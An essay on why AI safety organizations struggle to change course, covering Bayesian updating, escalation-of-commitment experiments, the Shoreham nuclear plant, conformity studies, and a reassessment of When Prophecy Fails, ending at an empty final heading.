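# How public stances and sunk commitments block learning in AI safety organizations

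## What it means for an organization to learn from acting

AI safety organizations try to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes severe harm, either through human misuse or because AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended. Advocacy groups campaign for laws on AI or for a halt to work on the most powerful systems. Some AI companies hope to build the technology without a catastrophe, and publish safety policies that set out the precautions they will take as their models grow more capable. Funders give money to people and projects they expect to lower the risk. Research nonprofits study how AI systems behave and how to make them safer, and publish the results for companies and governments to use.

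Much AI safety work is partly an experiment. An organization runs a campaign, adopts a policy or pays for a programme without knowing whether it will help, and intends to change course if things go badly. This plan only makes sense if the organization can change course. A public position or years of effort already spent can make that hard.

### Why the effects are hard to know in advance

An organization's theory of change is the chain of steps by which it expects its work to have its effect. An advocacy group might expect a protest to bring press coverage, the coverage to worry voters, the voters to move legislators, and the resulting law to slow the riskiest projects. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of succeeding if the previous step succeeds, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. The group can count newspaper articles within a week, but it may wait years to find out about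 the law, and a week of good coverage is weak evidence of what legislators will do.

For an AI company the chain is at least as long. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and later joined the AI company Anthropic, described it in a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said a company with leading models can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, test policies that regulators might later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. Critics answer that Anthropic's efforts to keep up with its rivals also encourage a race, which could cancel much or all of the benefit. Karnofsky thinks most competitors want to race anyway and would be delighted to see Anthropic leave.

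The dispute is also about whether an intervention does good or harm on balance, and not knowing this is usually called sign uncertainty. Karnofsky sees it even in work that looks entirely benign, such as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. A promising technique might draw people away from a different one that would have worked, or it might work well enough to give everyone a false sense of security. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that some group might use its better control over AI to seize power. Wiblin still put the odds at about 60 to 40 that the better sort of safety work, if it makes any difference, will have helped rather than hurt over 20 to 50 years. Over billions of years, 51 to 49 sounded more realistic to him, and Karnofsky put the long-run odds closer to even than that.

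*Quotes*, a compilation of recent warnings about such backfire effects, is more skeptical. Its compiler doubts that anyone can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to judge a project good or bad in expectation without being arbitrary. In one excerpt, the AI safety writer Wei Dai describes how a project could achieve its goal and still make matters worse. If researchers solve the safety problems that company leaders can easily see, the leaders may release a powerful system sooner, leaving less time to solve the problems they cannot see.

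More thinking does not reliably settle such questions. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) calls an idea a "crucial consideration" if it would overturn one's conclusion about where to direct one's efforts, and calls a series of them that point in opposite directions a "deliberation ladder". One example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It promises better medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also yield new weapons, which is a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, however, irresponsible people will build it, which favors funding it after all. But the responsible developers are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time left to prepare. Then again, serious preparation may begin only once a large project is under way, which is a reason to start one immediately. Bostrom adds two more reversals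 and sees no clear reason to think the ladder ends there. Bostrom suggests that part of the explanation is a lack of feedback. People can learn from the billions who have tried to live a good ordinary life, but hardly anyone has had feedback on attempts to improve the far future.

Acting is one way for an organization to get information. In *Toward a Model of Organizations as Interpretation Systems*, the management scholars Daft and Weick (1984) used the term "test makers" for organizations that "perform trials in order to learn what an error is", and "test avoiders" for those that accept whatever information reaches them. They argued that new organizations typically start as test makers and search less as they grow older and larger.

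An organization can learn only some things by acting. It can run a campaign and see whether legislators' staff return calls, or publish a safety policy and see whether rivals copy it, but it can't learn from either whether the world will be better off in a thousand years. If its doubts are mostly about the long-term outcomes in its theory of change, it will learn little about them by acting, however well it interprets the results.

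### Updating in proportion to the evidence

Updating means changing the probability assigned to a claim in proportion to the evidence, and changing conduct accordingly. In an organization, a few people usually make this judgment. As Daft and Weick point out, an organization's interpretation is really that of a relatively small group at the top.

How far should a result move them? That depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a rule equivalent to this one:

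odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose an organization gives its strategy a 60% chance of working, or odds of 1.5 (60 to 40). It then sees a bad result that is three times as likely if the strategy fails as if it works. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so the odds fall to 0.5, a probability of about 33%.

The same calculation can be done by counting 100 hypothetical organizations in this position, of which 60 have a strategy that works and 40 have one that fails. If the bad result occurs 20% of the time when a strategy works and 60% of the time when it fails, 12 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 will see it. Of the 36 organizations that see the bad result, 12, or one in three, have a strategy that works.

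Now suppose the leaders look at the same result and judge it only slightly unfavourable, with a ratio of 0.8. The odds go from 1.5 to 1.2, and the probability from 60% to about 55%. These leaders have admitted the news is bad and moved in the right direction, so they may well feel that they have learned something. But they have moved too little, and the error compounds with each result. After three independent results of this kind, the probability should be about 5%, but leaders who gave each one a ratio of 0.8 would still be at 43%.

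Scientists can often avoid this sort of error by designing an experiment so that they know in advance how probable each result is under each hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that people who begin with different opinions can then still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the data. AI safety organizations can rarely do this. For example, nobody has data on how often a sound protest strategy produces a hostile editorial. Someone has to judge the likelihood ratio, often after seeing the result, and that person is often the one who chose the strategy.

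### Where learning stops

Daft and Weick divide the process into scanning (collecting data), interpretation (giving the data meaning), and learning, which for them requires a new response or action. An organization can fail at any stage, and the failures look quite different.

Sometimes nobody gathers the evidence. A group holds a protest outside a company's offices and never asks anyone inside what they thought of it. A funder pays for a training programme and does not check what the participants did next. They may have no bad motive, since checking costs money and they have other projects to start. Daft and Weick report that many organizations monitor their surroundings unsystematically and search actively only in a crisis.

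An organization can also have the evidence and misread it. In *Organizational Learning*, a review of the field, Levitt and March (1988) observe that organizations draw their lessons from a small number of observations, that the causes of events are hard to untangle, and that it is often unclear what an organization should have expected to achieve. What people measure and how much of it they hope for also change over time. Having several goals makes interpretation harder. *The Plural of Goal*, a paper on learning under ambiguity, deals with outcomes that conflict across goals, so that what an organization learns depends heavily on how it interprets them. If a campaign doubles a group's membership but annoys the legislators it needs, its leaders can see success or failure depending on which result they look at.

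Levitt and March also describe how advocates of a failed policy, unlike its opponents, tend to say that people did not pursue it vigorously enough. This is sometimes true, since a good strategy with too little money will fail, and giving up on it would be a mistake. But almost any failure can be explained this way, and leaders who do so every time have in effect set the likelihood ratio close to 1, so no result can change their minds.

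In the remaining case, people read the evidence correctly but the organization carries on as before. The Systems Thinker's *Managing Organizational Learning Cycles* calls one version of this "fragmented learning", in which individuals change their view of how things work but the change never enters the organization's shared memory and procedures. If those individuals leave, the organization loses what they learned. For example, most of a group's staff might privately agree that a campaign backfired, while the fundraising letters, job descriptions and next year's plan are all written as if it worked.

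It matters which of these has happened, because a fix for one may do nothing for another. For example, better surveys won't help an organization that already knows its campaign failed but can't bring itself to stop.

### When carrying on is reasonable

An organization that keeps going after bad news may still have learned from it. Many early results are nearly as likely under a good strategy as under a bad one. Suppose a campaign for a new law has a 5% chance of winning in its first year if its strategy is sound and a 1% chance if it is not. A first year without a law then has a likelihood ratio of 95/99, or 0.96, so a 60% credence that the strategy is sound should fall only to 59%. Critics who call the campaign a failure at this point are misreading the evidence about as badly as the leaders in the earlier example, but in the opposite direction.

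A group that drops each new approach at the first disappointment is also liable to keep using an inferior method. Organizations get better at whatever they practise, so a new method may do poorly at first simply because it is new. Levitt and March call the resulting problem a competency trap, in which an organization does well enough with an inferior procedure to keep using it, and never gains enough experience with a better one to make the switch worthwhile.

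Whether to continue also depends on the stakes, especially on whether the strategy could do harm. Suppose continuing takes resources worth 2 units, a working strategy brings benefits worth 10, and a failing strategy achieves nothing. Continuing is then worthwhile at any probability of success above 20%, so the organization that correctly updated to 33% should carry on, with less confidence than before. But if a failing strategy does harm worth 4, perhaps by turning lawmakers against the cause, the break-even point rises to about 43%, and the organization should stop. Leaders who talked themselves into 55% will continue. After three such results, their estimate will still be just above the break-even point, even though the strategy has only about a 5% chance of working.

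So persistence alone is not much evidence of whether an organization is learning. Learning is blocked when something other than the evidence and the future stakes keeps the estimate high, or keeps the conduct unchanged after the estimate has fallen. One possible cause is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or reputation already spent that no later choice can recover. Five years spent on a campaign, for example, are gone whether it continues or not. The sums above leave out sunk costs because they count only what the organization stands to gain or lose by continuing. Skills and contacts built up along the way are not sunk costs, since they can still be useful.

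Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Barry Staw tested this pattern in an experiment published in 1976. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schon name General Motors, IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation as firms that stuck with a successful strategy after it had stopped working. They also point to the webs of interest that organizations build up around familiar ways of working.

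A public stance is a position that an organization has stated openly and that others identify with it. Examples can include support for a pause in AI development or a company's published safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. When an organization abandons a public stance, unlike a private plan, it has to face the people who joined, donated or took a job because of it, and some of them may leave. Unlike a sunk cost, that loss lies in the future, so leaders are right to count it when they decide what to do. But it has no bearing on whether the strategy works, and leaders make a mistake when they let it influence their judgment of that too.

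## How self-justification and sunk costs keep failing projects going

Leaders who know they should ignore sunk costs can still find it hard to do so. The classic explanation is self-justification, the wish to show oneself or others that an earlier decision was right.

Suppose the director of an advocacy group decides to spend the year's budget on a campaign for a new law. Several colleagues preferred a different plan, so everyone knows whose decision it was. Six months later, legislators' offices have stopped returning calls. The director's belief in their own good judgment now conflicts with the knowledge that they chose a failing campaign. The psychologist Leon Festinger called the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance. The director could relieve it by admitting the mistake, but concluding that the campaign needs more money is more comfortable, since a late success would show that the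 original decision was right. If the second round of spending also fails, the director will have a larger mistake to explain and the same reasons to continue.

If this account is correct, a new director who inherited the campaign should be quicker to cut it than the one who started it. The two directors should also differ little when the campaign is going well, because then neither has anything to justify.

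### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw tested both predictions in a 1976 experiment. He gave 240 business students a case about a company with falling earnings and asked them to play its financial vice president. Half chose whether the consumer products or industrial products division would get $10 million in extra research funding, and briefly wrote down their reasons. The other half read that another executive had already made this choice.

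The students then saw five years of results. For some, the division that got the money had recovered while the other one declined. For the rest it was the other way round. Finally, everyone divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they saw fit. On average, they gave these amounts to the division that had received the first investment:

| | The division did badly | The division did well |
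|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Another executive had chosen it | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

Students gave the most money to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it was failing. Those who had made the first choice gave $3.64 million more than those who hadn't after bad results, but only $0.83 million more after good ones, much as the self-justification account predicts.

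But the money was imaginary, and the exercise had no right answer, because a struggling division may need research funding more than a healthy one. Staw showed that responsibility changed what people did with the same information, but not that the students who invested more made a worse decision.

### Later attempts to find the effect

Other researchers have often failed to replicate Staw's result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used only the version of the experiment in which participants chose a division that then did badly. Some participants cut its funding and others split the money about evenly, so the participants as a group did not escalate. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, tested for escalation in advertising and product design and found little sign of it in seven comparisons with 365 people.

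The most direct failure to replicate came from Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. They translated Staw's case into Polish and analyzed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more to the division that had done well, regardless of who had chosen it. Responsibility made no detectable difference overall (p = 0.83) or in combination with bad results (p = 0.70). The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two groups, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

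Białek and colleagues changed the procedure by not asking participants to write down reasons for their first choice, because they thought writing reasons would confuse escalation with the effects of thinking harder about the material. This change might have weakened the effect if writing out a justification is part of what commits people to a decision. They also did not check whether participants understood the case, and only excluded people who finished very quickly or very slowly.

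The entry for *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications lists this failed replication and one other attempt, which it classes as mixed. A more recent study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports "partial support" for Staw's findings on personal responsibility. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance.

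Experiments with other designs have found more support for the theory. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, revisited Staw's question using the standard methods of experimental economics. They varied who had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a financial gain or loss. People reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and when the news meant a loss.

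*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes a cleaner test, because the researchers could calculate the odds. In the first of three experiments, 51 people in Germany played 100 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer for a bonus of up to €7.80. At each stage they could bet points to see another card or quit and keep the points they had left. They placed every bet themselves in half of the rounds, and the computer placed the first bets for them in the other half. After accounting for the odds of losing, players were more likely to continue after their own bets than after the computer's.

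Two further experiments gave the same result, and players continued more often after their own bets than after bets an algorithm had placed optimally. But players who had not placed the earlier bets more often made the opposite error of quitting when they should have continued. If the same is true of organizations, a leader with no stake in a strategy may see its failures more clearly but also give up on it too soon.

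### How strong the effect is

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a more favourable picture than the replications do. The main one on escalation, by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), covered more than 160 studies. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018) reports that the meta-analysis supported several causes: money and time already spent, responsibility for the first decision, expertise, confidence, anticipated regret, and threats to the decision-maker's ego, which were among the strongest. Sleesman and colleagues concluded that self-justification should be central to explaining escalation, though some of these findings can be explained in other ways. A confident expert, for example, may have better reasons to expect a recovery.

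A meta-analysis of about 100 sunk-cost effects, from research published between 1976 and 2013, found an average effect of about 0.5 standard deviations. The effect was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into a project, though the difference could easily be chance. An effect of 0.44 means that about two-thirds of people with a large sunk cost are more inclined to continue than the average person with a small one or none. Training in economics did not reliably protect people. In project decisions, the effect was larger when more time had passed between investments, which is worrying for anyone who has followed one strategy for years. The researchers could not tell whether this came from the money or the time, since people invest time too.

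These averages probably overstate the effect when people have something real at stake. Most of the studies asked people, often students, what they would do in an imaginary situation. When Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices, they found no evidence that people who had paid more used it more. Białek and colleagues point out that Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found the usual sunk-cost effect when participants responded to hypothetical scenarios, but the reverse when the same participants did a task where they acted on their decisions. Positive results are also easier to publish than null ones, which tends to push the averages up.

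The sunk-cost effect is therefore moderate in hypothetical decisions and inconsistent in real ones. Staw's more specific finding, that people invest most in a failing project they chose themselves, is weaker still. Several experiments show a similar effect, but not reliably enough to expect it in any particular case. There is also no good reason to expect a gap as large as Staw's, where responsibility raised funding for a failing division by almost 40%. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad news both contributed to escalation but neither was necessary for it.

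The implications for someone running an organization are less clear. Students in these experiments decide alone, in under an hour, about a company that won't matter to them afterward. A director may have spent years on a strategy and hired friends to carry it out, which could make the urge to continue much stronger. But a director also gets more than one chance to reconsider. When Jackson and colleagues gave 110 students repeated bad news about an aircraft project, the estimated share who chose to continue fell from 98% at the first opportunity to quit to 68% at the fourth. Those who continued also invested less money and grew angrier and less confident. The experiment had no comparison group that had invested nothing, so it can't show how much of the initial persistence came from sunk costs, but it does suggest that people eventually respond to bad news.

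### Other reasons to keep investing

Someone might also invest more in a failing project even if they don't care whether they were right. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional loss hurts less than the one before. This can make a bad gamble look attractive to someone who has already lost something.

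Suppose a project has lost $10 million, and spending another $5 million would give it a 25% chance of recovering the whole $15 million. Continuing would lose a further $1.25 million on average, so the sensible choice is to stop. But suppose, purely for illustration, that pain grows with the square root of the loss. For someone who counts losses from the start of the project, stopping brings √10, or 3.2, units of pain. Continuing brings a 75% chance of √15 units, which averages 2.9, so they will gamble. Someone who counts from today sees a 25% chance of gaining $10 million and a 75% chance of losing $5 million. If pleasure also grows with the square root of the gain, continuing brings an average of 0.8 units of pleasure and 1.7 of pain, so they will stop.

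This complicates how to read Staw's result, because a manager who inherits a project may well count losses only from the day they arrive. The first manager would then invest more even if neither had any interest in defending the original decision. The last poker experiment in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* provides some direct evidence for the loss explanation, since players bet more when the game described outcomes as losses rather than gains. Responsibility still mattered, so both explanations are probably partly right.

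Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed a simpler explanation in 2009. People usually choose an option because they think it is better, whereas people who inherit a choice may have preferred the alternative. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of responsibility with the effect of preference. When Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues measured preferences, they found that these explained the whole effect of responsibility.

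On this view, the people who persist may be reasoning well. Suppose one manager chooses a project, giving it a 60% chance of working, and another inherits it and gives it 40%. Both then see a result that is three times as likely if the project is failing as it would be if the project were working. If they update correctly, the first manager now gives the project a 33% chance and the second gives it 18%. The first should still be more willing to invest, although both have learned as much as they should from the result.

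Preference alone does not easily explain Staw's own figures, though. If people simply liked the division they chose, they should have favoured it about as much after good results as after bad ones, and they did not. Sleesman and colleagues also found that preference had only a small effect across the literature, not enough to explain all of the effect of responsibility. In the later poker experiments, both preference and responsibility made players more likely to continue.

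People may also persist because they hate waste, or hate to look wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three experiments that Hal Arkes published in 1996 and replicated the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason. Because looking wasteful is partly a matter of reputation, a leader can have a reason to continue even without a private need for self-justification.

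Finally, continuing a project can be the best way to find out whether it works. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance of working, would cost 4 units to complete and would bring benefits worth 10 if it worked. Committing now to complete it would lose 2 units on average. But suppose the organization could spend 0.5 units on another few months and then know for certain whether the programme works. It would then complete the programme only if it works, which gives it a 20% chance of gaining 6 units. That is worth 1.2 units on average, or 0.7 after paying for the extra months. Stopping now would give up this opportunity, especially if the team would disperse and be hard to reassemble.

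This argument only holds if the extra time will produce information and the organization will act on it. A leader who keeps asking for another few months is no longer using the time to learn. The argument also fits a 1999 experiment in which people increased their investment after ambiguous bad news but not after clear bad news. Those who invested more may have been waiting for better evidence, though an observer who saw only that group might think they were stubborn.

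### How a whole organization becomes committed

In the experiments so far, a single person makes the decision and could reverse it at any time. In organizations, contracts, debts and other people's jobs soon come to depend on a decision. Some people have tried to exploit this. An American nuclear industry executive once argued that nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion construction project, so the industry should get as many plants as possible under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time protesters challenged a licence, the executive said, a million tons of steel and concrete would already be in the ground.

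The best-known study of escalation in an organization, Jerry Ross and Barry Staw's *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993), traces the history of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the project in 1966 and expected it to cost about $75 million. It gave the plant up in 1989 after spending more than $5 billion, without ever selling any electricity from it.

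Ross and Staw argued that different forces kept the project going at different times. In the early years it looked like a good investment, because demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power was expected to be cheap. Then, as costs rose and the schedule slipped, managers who had championed the plant had to defend their judgment, often in public. Later, the company had spent so much on Shoreham that abandoning it without some way to recover the cost could have led to bankruptcy.

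By that stage the commitment no longer depended on the people who had made the original decision. The chief executive who took over in 1984 might have felt no need to defend the choice made in 1966, but the company still had its debts, and it kept trying to open the plant for several more years. The threat of bankruptcy gave the company a good reason to keep going, but its customers needed affordable electricity, and for them this was a poor reason to finish a power station.

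Part of this history may have a less psychological explanation. As a project nears completion, the remaining cost shrinks while the value of the finished product stays the same, so finishing can make sense even if starting was a mistake. If a plant worth $1 billion always seems to be $500 million from completion, continuing looks right every year, however much the company has already spent. The company's mistake is repeatedly underestimating the remaining cost. Some laboratory studies of sunk costs can't separate the effect of past spending from the effect of being near completion, because participants who had spent more were also closer to finishing.

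Opposition from outside the company ended the Shoreham project. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, federal regulators required emergency plans for the area around each nuclear plant. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, concluded in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in the planning, and the state supported the county. The company finished the plant but could not operate it commercially. In 1989 it agreed to hand Shoreham over to the state for one dollar, in return for electricity rate increases that would keep the company solvent.

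So the company stopped once opponents had blocked its plan and the state had made stopping affordable. Ross and Staw chose Shoreham because it is an extreme case, so it cannot show how often organizations get trapped this way. But it suggests that convincing an organization's leaders that their project has failed may not be enough to end it, if they cannot see how the organization would survive without it.

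### What an AI safety organization has already spent

Much of what AI safety organizations have spent has gone on people, and few own a large physical project such as a half-built power station. An advocacy group seeking a halt to frontier AI development might hire organizers who can run protests, while a group hoping to influence AI companies from within might hire engineers those companies respect. If either group changed its strategy, it could not recover the months it had spent on recruiting and training, and its director would have to tell some staff that the jobs they had accepted no longer existed.

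Relationships are similar. A policy group may have spent three years getting to know a few legislators, or the safety staff at one company. It can't recover the time it spent on dinners and briefings, but the trust it built may be worth a lot under one strategy and very little under another.

An organization may also have spent years writing reports, essays and testimony arguing for its approach. That effort is sunk, and any good reasoning in those documents will still hold if the strategy changes. Staw asked his students for only a few lines of justification, which nobody would quote back to them. The leaders of an AI safety organization have often justified their strategy at length and under their own names, and they are usually the ones who must later judge whether it is working.

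## How a public position becomes part of an organization's identity

An organization that announces a position may lose supporters if it later backs down. Even if nobody would mind the change, announcing the position may make the organization's people slower to change their minds, because they have come to think of the position as theirs.

### What happens when people record a judgment

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked 101 students at New York University to say which of three lines was the same length as another. Each student thought three others were judging the same lines, but the experimenters had planned the others' answers, which were unanimous and plainly wrong on 24 of the 36 trials. Some students sat with the others and answered aloud, while the rest sat behind partitions and pressed a button.

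Some students also wrote down their own judgment before learning what the others thought. They used either a sheet of paper that they signed and handed in, an unsigned sheet that they threw away, or an erasable pad that they wiped clean after each trial. On average, students went along with the wrong majority this many times:

| First judgment | Behind partitions | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Not written down | 5.92 | 7.08 |
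| Written on an erasable pad | 3.90 | not tested |
| Written on unsigned paper | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Written on signed paper | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Students who had written on paper rarely gave in, but signing the paper didn't make them any firmer. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that even the unsigned sheets felt public because someone could still see the writing. They may have been right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and each of these conditions had only 11 to 13 students. The experiment is better evidence that a lasting record commits people than that an audience does.

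The students who stuck to their first answer were also correct, so commitment made them more accurate. But in an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann (2018), reported in *Information Processing and Commitment*, the later information was useful. People who wrote down an initial estimate before receiving that information neglected it, and their final beliefs were substantially less accurate. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to an internal desire to be consistent. The two experiments suggest that commitment makes people discount whatever they hear next, whether or not it is useful.

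What people write down may affect whether they later change their minds. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) investigated whether people update more readily if they commit in advance to a prediction, or to a way of evaluating the evidence, since this leaves less room to reinterpret the result.

Organizations also argue for their positions, and arguing for a position may itself change what people believe. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view, in favour of higher tuition fees at their university, and others wrote a neutral essay. The researchers also varied how free people felt to refuse. According to dissonance theory, people who feel free to refuse should change their minds more, because they can't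 tell themselves that someone made them write the essay. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the high-choice and low-choice groups. But people who had argued against their own view moved towards the position in their essay, compared with those who wrote a neutral one.

*Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones, objects that participants in the low-choice group still felt fairly free, and that two reanalyses of the data found more attitude change among people who felt freer. That is only a correlation, and warming to the position might have made people feel freer. The dispute may not matter much for an organization, because someone who spends months writing the case for a policy will probably come to like it more, perhaps just from thinking of so many arguments for it.

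New staff may be especially prone to this. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, found that people who could recall little about an issue inferred their attitude partly from having agreed to advocate a position on it. If they were rewarded for advocating it, they attributed their agreement less to their own beliefs and concluded that they were less in favour. People who could recall more information supporting the position stayed favourable with or without a reward. A salary might therefore offer some protection, because employees can explain their advocacy as part of their job, while unpaid volunteers have to find another explanation.

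### How a stance changes who belongs

Suppose a group announces that it wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. People who agree will apply to work there, and people who think a halt would backfire will mostly apply elsewhere. Donors and members sort themselves in the same way. After a few years, almost everyone on staff supports a halt. Their agreement is almost no evidence that a halt is a good policy, because they would agree whether or not it was. New employees may still find it reassuring.

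Departures can keep an organization's view in place even if every individual updates correctly. If five of ten staff give the strategy an 80% chance of working and the other five give it 40%, the average is 60%. After a bad result that is three times as likely if the strategy is failing as if it is working, the first five should drop to 57% and the others to 18%, for an average of 38%. But if the five doubters then resign, the average among those who remain is 57%, almost what it was before the bad result. If the organization replaces them with five people at 80%, the average rises to 69%, and the organization is more confident than it was before the bad result.

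People do leave over such differences. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark divided the community into those who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, and safely, and those who oppose racing to build it at all. Someone who shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that the first camp held most of the money and influence in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and so no longer really identified as an effective altruist. We can't tell from one account how common this is, but each such departure leaves the movement with one less critic of its majority.

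A stance can also become an organization's name and purpose. The advocacy group PauseAI is named after the policy it wants, whereas the Center for AI Safety is named after a problem. The Center's staff could decide that their methods were wrong and adopt new ones under the same name, but if PauseAI's staff decided that a pause would do harm, they would have to explain what the group was still for. This is identity lock-in, where giving up a position would mean giving up part of what defines a person or organization.

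Individuals can also tie a belief to their identity. *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, by Cohen and colleagues, suggests that supporters of the death penalty may cling to the belief that it deters crime largely because this belief reinforces their identity as conservatives. Losing the belief would threaten that identity, so they judge contrary evidence defensively.

Finally, doubt can start to look disloyal. Deutsch and Gerard told 15 of their students, who sat behind partitions and wrote nothing down, that they were in a group competing with others and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students followed the wrong majority 12.47 times on average, about twice as often as students who had no group. Seven of the 15 mentioned, without prompting, that they felt an obligation to the other members, and nobody outside the group condition did. Yet following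 the majority hurt their group, because every wrong answer counted against it. The pressure is presumably stronger among colleagues who think they are trying to prevent a catastrophe than among strangers competing for theatre tickets.

Some people in AI safety describe such pressure. A member of the effective altruism community who co-founded an AI startup reported that another prominent member had publicly called them a "sellout and traitor" for it. The founder thought that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value for much of the community, even though the case for it rests on uncertain empirical claims. This is the view of someone with a company to defend. Another member also replied that the accusation was unreasonable, so the community was not united behind it. Still, anyone with private doubts about slowing AI down could have read the exchange and decided to keep quiet.

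### What survives of *When Prophecy Fails*

The usual example of a group whose beliefs hardened after contrary evidence comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

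Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the flood had been canceled because the group had spread so much light. Its members had previously shunned publicity, but now they called newspapers and looked for converts.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this story with magazines of the time and the researchers' notes, recently made available in Festinger's papers. The group had in fact been recruiting for months. In September, a UFO magazine printed a warning of the flood from Charles Laughead, one of Martin's main followers. Three days before the predicted date, Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

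Kelly also shows that the book treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book counts this as part of the quiet period. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive at the first predicted time, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book cites this as an example of vigorous recruiting.

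The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken pretended to be struggling with his faith and asked Laughead for help. Laughead tried to comfort him. He said he had given up just about everything, and added: "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". His answer is an unusually clear description of identity lock-in, but a researcher's pretense prompted it. Riecken then went back into the house and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened up and wrote the message that explained the missing flood.

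The group soon dissolved. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly calls this recanting, but Martin's remark sounds at least partly like a reinterpretation, as does Laughead's suggestion that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Kelly has better evidence that they stopped promoting the prophecy than that they privately admitted it was wrong.

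The remaining evidence is that some members defended the prophecy for a few days, in front of a hostile press and with encouragement from the researchers. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* replies that the theory never predicted that beliefs would always intensify or that the effect would last. It also cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians who accepted as true an article denying that Jesus was the son of God came to believe more strongly in his divinity. However, participants decided whether to accept the article, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

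Other religious groups have mostly done badly after a failed prophecy. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the group most often ends, and that earlier reviews overestimated how many groups survive because survivors are easier to find. Kelly also cites studies that found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less and that a Baha'i group lost members and conviction.

In a LessWrong discussion, *Debunking when prophecy fails*, one commenter noted that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues did what they had wrongly accused the cult of doing when they vigorously promoted their theory after their own prediction had failed. The commenter added that AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" relied on the book. The essay argues that groups can become more extreme after a setback because the moderates leave first. The book reports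 that several doubters left as the deadlines passed, but the remaining group soon fell apart too. The calculation about the ten staff doesn't depend on the book, though it assumes the organization survives long enough to hire replacements.

An AI safety organization is also unlikely to face a test as clear as a flood that does not arrive on the predicted day. Groups may usually collapse after an unmistakable failure, but that is weak evidence about what happens to a group whose campaign has merely gone worse than it hoped.

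### For and against a clear identity

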